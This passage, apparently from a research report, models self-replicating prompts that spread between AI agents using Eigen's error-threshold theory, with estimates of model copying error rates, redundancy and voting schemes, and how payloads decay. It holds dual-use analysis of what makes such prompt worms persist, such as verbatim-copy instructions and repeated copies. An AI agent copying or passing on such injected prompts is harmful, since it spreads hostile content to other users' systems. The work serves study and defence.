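When the effective error rate is small, the threshold condition is that ln σ must exceed the average number of damaging changes per copy. A prompt that averages two damaging changes per copy needs to recruit seven or eight times as many hosts as its variants, while one that averages 0.4 needs to recruit about 1.5 times as many. The most important quantity to measure is therefore the share of changes that are neutral. An impression that paraphrase "mostly" preserves the message is too vague, because it fits both 95 and 99 per cent, and a prompt with 95 per cent neutral changes suffers five times as many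 damaging ones as a prompt with 99 per cent, given the same total number of changes.

An earlier formula by Reidys and colleagues gives a more optimistic answer. It takes the fidelity to be Q + λ(1 − Q), where Q here is the chance of an exact copy, so the paraphrased prompt has a fidelity of 0.99. Takeuchi and colleagues object that this formula treats a copy with many changes as no more likely to be broken than a copy with one. They simulated 10,000 RNA molecules of 76 bases, with σ = 10 and about 40 per cent of single changes neutral. The population lost the master's shape at an error rate between 0.045 and 0.048. Their own formula predicted 0.05, whereas the earlier one predicted no threshold. The mistake would be worse for paraphrase, since the typical copy has many more changes.

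### Content that selection does not protect

L counts only the tokens that help the text spread. A prompt can carry other tokens, such as the baggage that Ken Thompson described in self-reproducing programs, and copying errors affect them just as often. But copies with errors in those tokens spread as well as intact ones, so the damage accumulates.

Suppose the near-verbatim prompt also carries an unselected passage of 500 tokens. With u = 0.0001, the passage survives one copying intact with probability 0.95. The probability that it is still intact falls to 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37, after 20 generations, and to below 1 per cent after 100. The 500 tokens that selection protects have the same error rate, but with σ = 1.5 the share of the population with all of them intact stays at 85 per cent indefinitely.

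This gives only limited protection against a harmful payload, because the number of intact copies can rise even as their share falls. If the number of hosts doubles each generation, there are about a million after 20 generations, and some 386,000 of them hold the passage intact. The passage decays faster under paraphrase. With an effective error rate of 0.002, even a 50-token passage has only about a one in seven chance of surviving 20 generations intact.

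A payload that makes hosts suspicious is lost faster than a passage that doesn't affect spread, because selection works against it. Suppose the intact 500-token passage lowers the number of new hosts by 10 per cent, and any error in it removes that handicap. After 20 generations, 13 per cent of copies then have the passage intact, compared with 37 per cent without the handicap. Assuming that a single error removes the handicap is a simplification, because a slightly misspelt threat can still make hosts suspicious, but selection would still lower the intact share. In the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues, harmful content spread less well than benign content.

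The same arithmetic applies to each part of a prompt separately. If a passage of l tokens multiplies the number of new hosts by a factor of s, copies without it recruit fewer hosts but have l fewer tokens to copy correctly, so selection keeps the passage only if s(1 − u)^l is greater than 1. A 100-token passage has to raise recruitment by 22 per cent at an effective error rate of 0.002, but by only 1 per cent at 0.0001. Bull and colleagues expect an error catastrophe in a real genome to look much like this, with the population losing the positions where errors do little harm and keeping those where they do a lot. A long prompt under heavy paraphrase would shrink to the parts that contribute most to spreading.

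### Where the assumptions fail

The calculations so far assume that token errors are independent. Language models are more likely to make errors in clusters, because each new token depends on those before it and one departure leads to others. For example, a host might copy a 500-token prompt exactly 95 times in 100 and rewrite a fifth of it the other five times. Its average error rate is 0.01 per token. If errors were independent, that rate would produce one exact copy in about 150 attempts, but this host's fidelity is 0.95. At a given average error rate, clustering therefore helps a lineage survive, and an estimate that assumes independence can make copying look far worse than it is.

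The effects of changes may also depend on one another. Takeuchi and colleagues checked this on a yeast RNA molecule of 76 bases. Among variants with five changes that were each harmless alone, about 35 per cent had lost the shape. In other variants, one change made up for another, and overall these rescues slightly outweighed the losses. The simple formula still predicted the threshold well because, near the threshold, copies that kept the shape had only about 1.5 changes on average. A paraphrased prompt with 40 changes is far outside that range. The words in a model's paraphrase are chosen to fit one another, which should make rescues common, but several slight changes that soften the tone could also add up to a text that no longer moves anybody to act. It is not yet known which effect is larger.

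Error rates also vary from host to host. Suppose a prompt needs its exact 500 tokens, and half the hosts it reaches copy it at an error rate of 0.0001 while the other half paraphrase it. Averaging the fidelities of the two groups gives about 0.48, so the master survives if σ exceeds 2.1. Putting the average error rate of about 0.1 into the formula would wrongly give a fidelity of practically zero. Averaging the fidelities works when each host passes the prompt to several others, because the accurate hosts keep the lineage going, but in a single chain one paraphrasing host ends it.

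When different models copy from a shared pool, one model's limits can also affect the whole pool. Stenzel and colleagues started with a pool of texts in several languages and had three models rewrite them in turn. Mistral generally answered in the language it read, but TinyDolphin, which handles other languages poorly, always answered in English, and the pool soon became English only. In that experiment, each new text replaced an old one, so Mistral could not preserve the texts that TinyDolphin overwrote.

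In Eigen's model, the same machinery copies every sequence, whereas a prompt can influence how it is copied, most obviously by including an instruction to copy it verbatim. Suppose 20 extra tokens persuade hosts to copy a 200-token prompt at an error rate of 0.0001 instead of paraphrasing it at an effective rate of 0.002. Fidelity rises from 0.67 to 0.98, so each host leaves 46 per cent more working copies, even though the instruction does not increase the number of hosts that copy the prompt. If models follow the instruction, selection would protect it well, because copies that lose it would be paraphrased from then on and deteriorate quickly.

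Tejero and colleagues modeled sequences of 20 units and gave those with more than ten errors a different copying accuracy from the rest. This did not move the threshold, but the population beyond it was closer to the master sequence or farther away, depending on how the accuracy differed. By analogy, poor copying of badly damaged prompts should matter little to the original's survival. The analogy is loose because a single error in the right place might disable a prompt's instruction to copy it verbatim.

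A prompt might lead an agent to copy it as a file, and no error threshold applies to a lineage that spreads that way. But perfect copying is a disadvantage if conditions change. According to *Error Thresholds on Dynamic Fitness-Landscapes*, a theoretical paper on replicators whose best sequence shifts over time, copying can be too accurate as well as too inaccurate. A lineage that produces too few variants gives selection too little to work with, so it cannot follow the moving optimum. For prompts, the optimum moves when a company replaces a model or adds a filter. A prompt that every host copies exactly would then stop spreading in all of them at once, unless someone rewrote it.

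The single-peak assumption also fits prompts poorly, since a message can be put in many ways. Szilágyi and colleagues calculated the threshold for all 65,536 sequences of 16 bases that use only G and C. Sequences with more harmless single changes tolerated more errors. When the researchers replaced the set of sequences sharing a shape with an equally large random set, the threshold became much stricter. Having many working versions therefore helps little unless an ordinary copying error usually turns one into another. A prompt's tolerance for copying errors would then depend on whether the rewording a model naturally chooses is among the wordings that spread.

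Selection can also improve this tolerance. In simulations by Takeuchi and colleagues, the share of neutral changes rose from 31 to 40 per cent as the population evolved. Szilágyi and colleagues selected only for keeping the shape, in populations of 500 over 5,000 generations, and some molecules came to tolerate errors better than 95 per cent of random sequences did. A prompt that passed through many paraphrasing hosts could similarly evolve towards wordings that survive paraphrase. Its fidelity would then be higher than any estimate based on the founder, though the founder's wording would be lost.

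The assumption that errors are random is probably the most seriously wrong. A random substitution usually produces nonsense, but a model's rewording usually makes sense, which raises λ. Models also often correct misspelt words, whereas copying restores an RNA variant with one wrong base only about once in 800 attempts in the example of section two. Suppose hosts correct a misspelling 99 times in 100 and introduce it once in 1,000. Without selection, the share of copies with the right spelling settles at 0.99/(0.99 + 0.001), or 99.9 per cent.

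The same tendency works against content the hosts would be unlikely to write themselves. If they tone down an unusual claim in one copy out of ten and never restore it, selection has to offset a loss of 10 per cent per generation for that claim alone. Without selection, only 12 per cent of copies still contain the original claim after 20 generations. The threshold is therefore higher for content that models would have written anyway and lower for content they tend to alter, a difference that a single value of u does not capture.

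Finally, the theory assumes that each host carries one text. Wilke points out that viruses break this assumption when several particles infect one cell, and that few theorists have studied the case. An agent's context window can also contain several versions of a prompt, and the agent may blend them. Bull and colleagues note that such mixing can lower the error threshold, because near the threshold the rare master mostly mixes with damaged variants. However, mixing could also reassemble an intact text from damaged ones.

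### What a measurement would need

No one appears to have published a measured error threshold for self-replicating prompts. The closest experiments each cover part of the problem. Stenzel and colleagues measured how long models take to fall into repetition. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured how many agents an ideology infected at each hop and how much of it remained. Hintze counted exact copies, but of programs that tiny models had memorised. None measured both the error rate per token and how well the original spread compared with its damaged copies.

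To estimate u, researchers need many copies of the same text, made by the same host model at the same settings, and lower rates require more copies. At a rate of 0.0001 per token, a 500-token text must be copied about 500 times to produce 25 errors, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of 20 per cent. If 100 copies of that text contain no errors, the true rate is probably somewhere between zero and 0.00006. Researchers should also report whole-copy fidelity, the fraction of copies with no errors, because the average rate doesn't show whether errors cluster in a few copies. They should repeat the count for several lengths and several models.

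To estimate λ and σ, researchers have to test the miscopied texts. They give each one, and the original, to fresh hosts and count how many hosts take it up and pass it on. Suppose the original succeeds with 30 per cent of hosts and its variants with 20 per cent, which gives a superiority of 1.5. Detecting that difference with 80 per cent reliability takes about 290 trials of each, by the usual statistical standard. The paraphrased prompt in the example above needs a superiority of about 1.5 to survive, so researchers could not tell from a small study whether it was on the safe side of its threshold.

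R depends on the fraction of contacted hosts that take up a text and on how many hosts a typical agent contacts. Trials can measure the first, as long as researchers record refusals separately from garbled copies. The second depends on deployment and has to come from the logs of real systems. Even with both, an estimate of R would apply only to particular hosts and instructions. For example, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning made agents almost immune, which lowers R without changing how accurately agents copy.

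A direct test would use harmless text in a closed population of agents. Researchers could raise the error rate in steps, for instance by raising the sampling temperature, and look for the point at which the original disappears. They could also add a passage that has no effect on spreading. Its rate of decay would measure copying errors over the whole lineage, in the same hosts and conditions. If the content meant to help the text spread decayed just as fast, selection would not be maintaining it.

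## What redundancy can and cannot repair

Eigen's limit assumes that every damaging error is permanent, because later copies inherit it. Redundancy, or carrying the same information more than once, can make errors repairable. If an error damages one copy of a passage and leaves another intact, a reader who compares the two may be able to repair the damage. Engineers build this kind of repair into data storage and communication networks, and living cells do something similar with their genes. Whether it could work for a self-replicating prompt depends largely on who would compare the copies.

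### Three copies and a vote

The simplest scheme is the repetition code. The sender writes the message three times. The receiver lines up the copies and, at each place, keeps the unit that at least two of them share. If two copies have "nine" where the third has "seven", the receiver keeps "nine". The vote goes wrong only when at least two copies have an error at the same place. If each copy has an error there with probability u, independently of the others, the probability of a wrong result is

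3u²(1 − u) + u³ ≈ 3u²

because there are three ways to choose the two faulty copies. An error rate of 0.01 falls to about 0.0003. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (2026) gives the general formula for any number of copies, and for five copies it comes to about 10u³. These formulas are slightly pessimistic for tokens, since two faulty copies will often contain different wrong tokens and the vote then ends in a tie.

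The lower rate replaces u in Eigen's formula. The table shows the longest message that selection can keep when σ = 10.

| Error rate u | One copy | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 20 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 81 | 267 |
| 0.01 | 229 | about 7,700 | about 234,000 |

At an error rate of 0.01, voting among three copies raises the message limit from 229 units to about 7,700, which take up some 23,000 units of text. At 0.2, the rate of token changes in section three's paraphrased prompt, tripling the text only doubles the limit, because voting helps less as the error rate rises.

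The receiver also has to vote on each unit separately, not on whole copies. With 100 units and an error rate of 0.01 per unit, a single copy is exact 37 per cent of the time. At least two of three copies are exact only 30 per cent of the time, so requiring two exact copies is worse than trusting one. Voting unit by unit across the three copies recovers the whole message 97 per cent of the time.

Language models can benefit from this kind of voting. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had models solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, that takes more than a million moves. For each move, their software sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of any other. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, their formula gives the whole run about a one in three chance of success with k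 = 3 and a 99 per cent chance with k = 4. The software also discarded answers whose form suggested a high risk of error, especially of errors that other samples would share.

Voting among three copies removes only independent errors. Suppose that one error in ten comes from a habit of the host model and appears in all three copies. At a total error rate of 0.01, the length limit is then about 1,850 units, instead of the 7,700 it would be if all errors were independent, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 2,301. A language model probably makes many shared errors, given the rewording habits described in section one. It may also repeat a mistake from the first copy when it writes the second, because the first is already in its context window.

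The host must also write out three corrected copies every generation. If hosts voted only every tenth generation, errors would build up between votes, and nearly nine times as many per generation would get through.

### Spare copies without repair

Suppose that hosts pass on all three copies, errors included, and nobody compares them. If a copy survives each generation intact with probability 0.9, one copy has a 12 per cent chance of being intact after 20 generations. The chance that at least one of three is intact is 32 per cent. That chance also falls to 12 per cent after 30 generations, so tripling the text delays the drop to that level by ten generations. Carrying ten copies would delay it by about 21.

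A text with one working copy of the passage spreads as well as a text with three, so selection does not preserve the extra copies, and they decay until only one still works. Selection can keep that last copy if 0.9σ is greater than 1, which is the same condition as for a text that never had extra copies. Redundancy without repair therefore delays the loss of information but does not change the error threshold.

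Redundancy can even lower the limit on message length. If damaged copies confuse the host, so that all three copies must be correct, the longest message at u = 0.01 and σ = 10 falls from 229 units to 76.

### Who does the repairing

In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, a program outside the models counted the votes. Ordinary agent software has no such program for the messages it carries. Communication software protects messages in transit, for instance with a checksum, a number computed from the text that the receiver can recompute and compare. But as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out, a message can arrive successfully and still contain incomplete or corrupted information. If a model garbles a text while writing it, the sending software computes the checksum from the garbled version, so the receiver's checksum matches. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) states as a premise,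 without measuring it, that standard agent systems give the receiver no way to verify the intended meaning.

A reader who could recognise the right word on sight would need only one good copy of it. *Dense auto-hetero associative memories applied to noisy communication channels* (2026) analyses this case. With three copies and an error rate of 0.01, all three are wrong for only one word in a million. The host language model might come close to being such a reader, because it can often tell which word belongs in a sentence. According to *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), models often answer correctly despite typing errors in the question, which implies that they recover the intended meaning, though sometimes imperfectly.

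Yue, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Error Control Coding with Foundation Models for Future Communications*, turned this ability into a method for receiving damaged transmissions. The receiver looks for the message m that makes

P(y | m) · P(m)

as large as possible. The first factor is the probability of receiving the signal y if the sender sent m, and the second is the probability of the message itself, estimated by a language model. They tested the method on English text in blocks of eight characters. At one noise level, it failed on fewer than one block in 100,000, less than a tenth of the estimated minimum for any receiver that treats all messages as equally likely. The advantage disappears if the text has no structure for the language model to exploit.

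P(m) favours ordinary messages, which is a problem when the original was unusual. Suppose that one coffee recipe in 1,000 calls for salt instead of sugar, and that a careless copyist turns "sugar" into "salt" once in 100 copies. A recipe that calls for salt is then genuine only 9 per cent of the time. A reader who goes by probability will change it to sugar, which is right ten times out of eleven but destroys every genuine recipe for salted coffee. If the copyist made that mistake only once in 10,000 copies, 91 per cent of such recipes would be genuine and the reader should leave them alone. Even with the careless copyist, a recipe would almost certainly be genuine if three independent copies all said "salt". Redundancy can protect unusual content from a reader's corrections, provided that the reader gives the copies their proper weight.

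Yue and colleagues accept that generative repair can invent content, so they ask the model for several reconstructions, encode each one again and keep the one closest to the received signal. A host that receives a reworded prompt has no separate signal to check against, only the text itself, which already includes the changes that earlier hosts made.

Hosts don't correct consistently either. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that transcribe historical Uruguayan documents, reports that one model corrected the misspelling "avejas" to "abejas" (bees) but preserved "permamentes". Corrections can also be biased in one direction, which is more serious for a prompt. When agents in the chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues retold an ideology in their own words, the content often moved towards something "more palatable to the agents". In one chain, a claim that agents depend on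 American technology became a remark about the Linux computers they ran on. The evidence for this bias comes from reading transcripts, so it is only suggestive.

A host may also leave a false statement uncorrected. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had a small model rewrite briefs of twelve invented facts six times in a row. After the third rewriting, Zeng's software replaced one person's name with another and let the chain continue, alongside a chain that kept the true name. The wrong name survived to the end in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format of the brief, and the true name in 86 to 100 per cent. The model therefore preserved both about equally well. Zeng notes that nothing else in the brief implied the right name, so no reader could have corrected it.

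Researchers who study culture have long argued over whether people copy ideas or reconstruct them. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes the anthropologist Dan Sperber's view that people reconstruct an idea from what they already have in mind instead of replicating it, and cites experiments that show both processes. Reconstruction can be very accurate. Miton and DeDeo (2022), in *The Cultural Transmission of Tacit Knowledge*, modelled a skill such as horse riding as 30 choices that constrain one another, as the position of a rider's hands constrains that of the back. A teacher fixed only four of the choices, and the learner settled the rest by looking for a combination that fitted together. About 70 per cent of learners reproduced all 30 choices exactly. The others often got many wrong, and 20 wrong choices were about as common as three, because one wrong choice led to others.

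By analogy, a few surviving phrases might lead a host model to regenerate a whole message, but only if the model's training makes that message stable. An arbitrary name or number has no such support, and a failed reconstruction may produce a different message that is just as coherent.

### Proofreading, double strands and hypercycles

Cells do not rely on plausibility. Many enzymes that copy DNA proofread: they compare each new base with the original and remove a wrong one before going on. *Error Catastrophe Can Be Avoided by Proofreading Innate to Template-Directed Polymerization* (2021) shows how much a related effect could achieve without special enzymes. In its model, a wrong unit faces another test at each later step of copying. If n steps remain, counting the unit's own, its effective error rate is

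u^n / (u^n + (1 − u)^n)

With u = 0.1, the error rate is 0.1 for the last unit, 0.012 for the one before it and 0.0014 for the one before that. The whole copy is then correct about 89 per cent of the time, whatever its length, whereas ordinary copying of 100 units would succeed about three times in 100,000. The formula is an estimate for a limiting case, but it shows that a threshold need not become stricter as sequences grow.

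*When Copying Is Hard* (2026) presents CopyGen, an engineered counterpart for language models. It is added to a finished model, where it detects when the model should be copying, proposes a passage from the source and checks it token by token. It improved exact copying across several models and tasks. Whoever runs the model has to install it, and it would help every text the model copies, whether or not the text replicates itself.

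The two strands of DNA are redundant because each determines the other. When chemical damage changes a base, enzymes can often recognise the damage, cut out the base and use the opposite strand to replace it. A copying mistake is harder to repair because both bases are normal but don't match. Some bacteria chemically mark the older strand, so repair enzymes correct the newer one. A host with two conflicting copies of a prompt and no such mark could detect an error, but would need a third copy or some other evidence to correct it.

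Eigen and Schuster proposed a way to carry more information without more accurate copying, by splitting it among several short sequences, each below its own error threshold. At u = 0.01 and σ = 10, four sequences of 200 units could hold 800 units between them, compared with 229 for a single sequence. If the four replicated independently, the fastest would displace the others. Eigen and Schuster therefore proposed linking them in a hypercycle, in which each sequence helps to copy the next and the last helps to copy the first. Because each depends on its predecessor, none can outgrow the others for long.

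The hypercycle's known weakness is parasites. A mutant may still receive help from its predecessor but give none to its successor. If it is also copied faster than the member it came from, it replaces that member and the cycle breaks down. Obermayer and Frey discuss one remedy, enclosing the molecules in small compartments so that they mostly help others in the same compartment, but then replicators and compartments have to arise together. Obermayer and Frey also modelled two groups of enzymes that preferentially copy each other, and found that maintaining both was harder than maintaining one group that copies itself. In 2012 researchers demonstrated a cooperative network of RNA fragments in the laboratory, though it was not a strict hypercycle.

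Prompts that improved one another's copying would probably have the same weakness. A text that made its host copy more carefully would benefit every other text in the context window, including competitors that contributed nothing.

### What the extra copies cost

Even if a vote corrects every error, the longer text may put off hosts. Section three's near-verbatim prompt of 500 tokens, with an error rate of 0.0001 per token, has a fidelity of 0.95. Repeating the text three times and taking a vote would raise that to almost 1, but if the tripled text put off more than 5 per cent of hosts, it would leave fewer working copies than the single version. The paraphrased prompt of 200 tokens, with an effective error rate of 0.002, would benefit more. Its fidelity would rise from 0.67 to almost 1, so it could lose up to a third of its hosts and still leave as many working copies as the single version.

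Voting is hardest when the copies are paraphrased. Three paraphrases of a sentence may have few tokens in common, so the host would have to compare their meanings. Meyerson and colleagues counted only answers that matched exactly, but suggest that a language model could judge equivalence instead. That would bring back the host's bias toward ordinary content. A passage that appears three times is also easier for a person or a filter to notice, which would lower the transmission number R.

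Repeating only the important parts of a message adds less text than repeating all of it. Yue and colleagues propose giving stronger protection to the few tokens that decide a message's meaning, such as a negation. The other tokens would still decay at the old rate.

Training can produce redundancy without anyone designing it. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025), artificial agents that learned to communicate over a faulty channel developed messages that a listener could still use with some tokens hidden. The agents were not language models, and the listener only had to pick the right candidate, whereas the host of a self-replicating prompt would have to write the message out again with its redundancy restored. Hintze studied a genome read by majority vote, but in digital replicators rather than prompts.

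No published experiment appears to have measured whether language models repair a redundant message when they pass it on. Zeng lists, among the cases left untested, errors that redundancy could expose. A suitable experiment would give models one, three or five copies of a harmless text, damage some of them and count how often the next host wrote out a full set of corrected copies. It would also have to account for the effect of repetition on copying, since *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) both report that models copy repetitive strings less accurately.

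## How accurately models copy text in one pass

Language models copy repetitive text less accurately than varied text, even though repetition gives a message spare copies of its content. This is probably because of how they track their position in the text while copying. In four studies from 2026, researchers asked models to reproduce a text exactly in one pass and counted the error-free copies. None of the texts was a self-replicating prompt, but a host that follows an instruction to copy a prompt verbatim performs much the same task.

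### Random and repetitive strings

*Copying Under Repetition* tested how accurately GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters, using 50 strings of each length and kind. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly, but they often failed when the letters came in runs averaging about 100 or when the whole string was a single letter. When asked to copy a string of 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote far too many, stopped early or wrote nothing. Across all lengths, it returned an empty reply to 43 of the 250 strings made of runs and 69 of the 250 made of a single letter, but to none of the random ones.

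In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. One task was to copy strings made from two symbols, 128 to 4,095 symbols long, with 50 strings in each of five length bands. They chose strings with many repeated stretches. Some were 95 per cent one symbol and 5 per cent the other. They built others by writing a string twice with a random symbol in between, then repeatedly doing the same to the result. All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50 per cent.

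Their other task was closer to everyday work. The models had to turn 200 to 500 measurements from a simulated experiment, such as the readings of a swinging pendulum, into a Python list. The values repeated in cycles of 2 to 10, and the models failed here too. Wen and colleagues let Gemini do only a little reasoning before it answered and turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen, so the scores may understate what these models can do with more reasoning.

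Another test varied only the amount of repetition. The researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 letters to make a 1,000-letter string, then flipped each letter with a probability between 2 and 30 per cent. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all copied less accurately when more of the repeated pattern was left intact.

### How a model keeps its place

There are two obvious ways for a model to copy a text. It can count the tokens it has written, so that after 411 tokens it writes the 412th token of the source. Or it can search the source for the last few tokens it wrote and write whatever follows them. Wen and colleagues call these the position-based and context-based methods. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models had already found parts, called induction heads, that use the context-based method.

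Local matching works well as long as the last few tokens occur only once in the source. In a random string of 3,000 letters, the chance that a given stretch of five letters also occurs somewhere else is about one in 4,000. If the string uses only two symbols, there are just 32 possible stretches of five, and each would occur about 94 times. A model would then need to match about 24 symbols to locate its place as reliably as it could with five letters. In a string of one repeated letter, every place looks the same, so a model can't use matching to determine when to stop.

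Wen and colleagues conjecture that language models use a mixture of both methods. They trained a small two-layer model to copy strings and examined its attention, which determines which earlier tokens a model uses to produce the next one. Part of the first layer attended to the fixed markers around the string, which helps in keeping count, and another part matched local context. On a string that the model miscopied, the last layer attended to the correct place and also to wrong places nearby, spaced at regular intervals. This is direct evidence only for a small model. The evidence for the commercial models is indirect, in that their accuracy falls with both length and repetition, as the mixture would predict.

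Models may still be able to keep count despite this failure. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can copy two-symbol strings by position if it has two layers, but not if it has one and represents position in the usual ways. Commercial models have many more layers. Training appears to favour local matching because it is easier to learn and usually works.

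These tests used artificial strings, so the consequences for a redundant prompt can only be inferred. If a prompt contains the same paragraph three times, a host in the middle of a sentence will find that its last few words match three places in the source. All three continue with the same word, so the ambiguity does no harm. At the end of the paragraph, however, two of the matches lead into another copy and one leads to whatever follows, so the host could easily write two copies or four. The paragraph would survive, but the number of spare copies would drift from one generation to the next.

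Local matching might even repair errors. If one of the three copies contains a wrong word, the other two still have the right one. A model that draws on all three about equally would tend to write the right word in every copy, in effect taking the majority vote described in section four. If two copies shared the error, the model would tend to spread it to the third. In the test with repeated blocks, the models had to reproduce the flipped letters, so restoring the original pattern would have counted as a failure. Because the scores don't separate such repairs from other mistakes, they show that repetition makes exact copying harder, but not that it makes a message less likely to survive.

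Ordinary prose seldom repeats a run of six or seven words, so by this reasoning a prompt without deliberate repetition should behave more like the random letters than like the two-symbol strings. But prose brings a different difficulty, because a model has learned how sentences usually continue.

### Passages from real documents

The tests in *When Copying Is Hard* include natural text. Each task gave a model a source text and asked it to reproduce part of it exactly. Any difference other than harmless spacing and blank lines counted as failure. The model had to extract clauses from company contracts into a structured format (141 test items), quote a passage from a scientific article (145), quote a block of code after explaining it (229) or reproduce a long string resembling an encryption key (250).

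DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in this comparison, copied 99 per cent of the random keys exactly, along with 97 per cent of the code, 77 per cent of the passages from articles and 56 per cent of the contracts. The keys were the easiest to copy even though nothing in a random string helps predict the next character, which suggests that copying tokens was not the main difficulty. For the natural passages, the model also had to work out where the requested text began and ended. In one reported failure of this kind, a smaller model asked for a full laboratory procedure stopped after the first sentence, apparently because it took the full stop for the end of the passage.

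A host model would face the same problem with a self-replicating prompt, which usually arrives surrounded by other text. The model has to identify which part of its context window to reproduce, and a copy that omits the last sentence may lose the part the prompt needs to spread.

Errors inside a passage occurred where the correct token and its nearest rival had similar scores, as when the smaller model wrote "Ipv" for "IPv" in the middle of a key. At most positions the correct token scored far higher, so a mistake was unlikely. Random sampling made little difference. At a temperature of 0.7, with the least likely tokens excluded, the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B copied 76 to 77 per cent of the article passages exactly, compared with 77 per cent when it always took the top-scoring token. Most of its failures therefore seem to be systematic rather than random.

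If a model miscopies the same passages every time, a score of 77 per cent could mean that it copies about three quarters of texts almost perfectly and almost never copies the rest that well. Averages over many texts can't show whether this is the case. If it is, a prompt that the model copies badly would gain nothing from reaching more hosts that run the same model. In a lineage, the variants that spread would be those whose wording the model happens to copy well.

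The wording of the instruction also mattered. When the request to copy article passages was reworded in two ways, Qwen3-8B scored 78 per cent with one version and 56 per cent with the other. On code, the two rewordings gave 71 and 90 per cent, compared with 80 for the original. A verbatim-copy instruction that changes slightly in each generation could therefore become more or less effective even when its meaning stays the same.

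### From scores to error rates

Solving section two's fidelity formula for u, which again assumes independent errors, gives approximately

u ≈ −ln(Q) / L

where Q is now the measured fraction of exact copies. A study of numbers copied into code gives usable figures. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, had eleven openly available models write Python code containing 100, 300 or 500 numbers, each with 28 digits. They ran each model about 200 times at each length and counted a run as perfect if every number appeared in the code exactly.

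OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a model with 20 billion parameters, was perfect in 99 per cent of its runs with 100 numbers. If a token holds up to three digits, as is common, each number takes 11 tokens, including one for the decimal point. The list then has about 1,100 tokens, and

u ≈ −ln(0.99) / 1,100 ≈ 0.01005 / 1,100 ≈ 0.000009

or about one error in 110,000 tokens. The table applies the same calculation to other results. The three rows on letters come from *Copying Under Repetition*, whose researchers trained small six-layer models from scratch to do nothing but copy. These rows average three training runs of a model with rotary position encoding, the method most current language models use to represent position.

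| Text | Model | Exact copies | Length in tokens | Estimated u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 long numbers | gpt-oss-20b | 99% | about 1,100 | 0.000009 |
| 100 long numbers | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 94.5% | about 1,100 | 0.00005 |
| 100 long numbers | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 66.5% | about 1,100 | 0.0004 |
| Random letters | small copying model | 97.2% | 1,993 | 0.00001 |
| Letters in long runs | small copying model | 80.9% | 1,993 | 0.0001 |
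| One letter repeated | small copying model | 25.7% | 1,993 | 0.0007 |
| Passages from articles | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.2% | perhaps 140 | 0.0018 |

The last estimate is the weakest. The length is a guess based on the researchers' copying method, CopyGen, which accepted a median of 140 tokens at a time with Qwen3-8B. The score also counts failures to find the right passage, so the error rate for copying alone is probably lower. The figure for one repeated letter is also uncertain, because the three training runs gave very different results.

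The estimates differ by a factor of about 200. Section three uses a rate of one error in 10,000 tokens for near-verbatim copying, which is within this range. A 500-token prompt would have a fidelity above 0.99 at the lowest rate in the table and about 0.40 at the highest. At the lowest rate, almost any advantage over its variants would be enough for the master to persist, while at the highest it would have to recruit more than 2.5 times as many hosts as they do. Most of these estimates put the error threshold well beyond the length of an ordinary prompt when a host tries to copy varied text exactly.

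### Why one error rate is not enough

Failures cluster, as section three suggested they might, and they cluster differently in different models. With 100 numbers, the small and large Llama models each missed about a third of a number per run on average. But 94.5 per cent of the small model's runs were perfect, compared with 66.5 per cent of the large model's. The large model's imperfect runs missed about one number each, while the small model's missed between five and six. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was also perfect 94.5 per cent of the time, but its failed runs missed about 48 numbers on average. Two models with the same fidelity can thus produce very different failures. A copy missing one number in 100 may still work as a variant, but one missing half of them probably won't.

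The error rate also depends on length. At the rate gpt-oss-20b showed with 100 numbers, about 97 per cent of its runs with 300 numbers would be perfect, but none were. No model had a perfect run with 300 or 500 numbers in 4,400 attempts. Haque and colleagues suspect that a limit on output length cut some runs short, and their figures support this. The best run of gpt-oss-20b contained 265 numbers when the list had 300 and 259 when it had 500. For the larger gpt-oss-120b, the counts were 269 and 271. Copying errors would be unlikely to stop both models near the same count at both lengths.

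A limit on length does not explain why 45 per cent of all runs at 300 numbers, and 57 per cent at 500, contained none of the numbers. Haque and colleagues call this derailment, meaning that the model writes something that looks like the requested code but lacks the data. At 300 numbers, gpt-oss-20b typically copied 214, but a quarter of its runs contained none.

Wen and colleagues saw the collapse without any such limit on output in a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained to copy strings made of two symbols. It copied 99.6 per cent of strings exactly at a length of about 1,000, the longest it had trained on, but 26.8 per cent at 2,000 and none at 4,000. The first two scores imply error rates (u) of 0.000004 and 0.00066 per symbol, so u rose about 160-fold when the length doubled. In *Copying Under Repetition*, a model with an experimental way of representing position copied an average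 of 98 per cent of random strings exactly at lengths between 2,008 and 5,000. At 5,008 it copied 0.35 per cent, because its method gives the same label to positions 5,005 apart.

Eigen's limit, ln σ / u, assumes that the error rate u is the same at every length, so a rate measured on short texts can give a badly wrong limit for long ones. At the rate Wen and colleagues' model showed at 1,000 symbols, a master with a superiority of 10 could be more than half a million symbols long. But the model produced no exact copies at 4,000 symbols, where no superiority would help. It is safer to use the condition σQ > 1, with the fidelity Q measured at the length in question. At 2,000 symbols, where Q was 0.268, the master would need a superiority above 3.7.

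### What a more capable model adds

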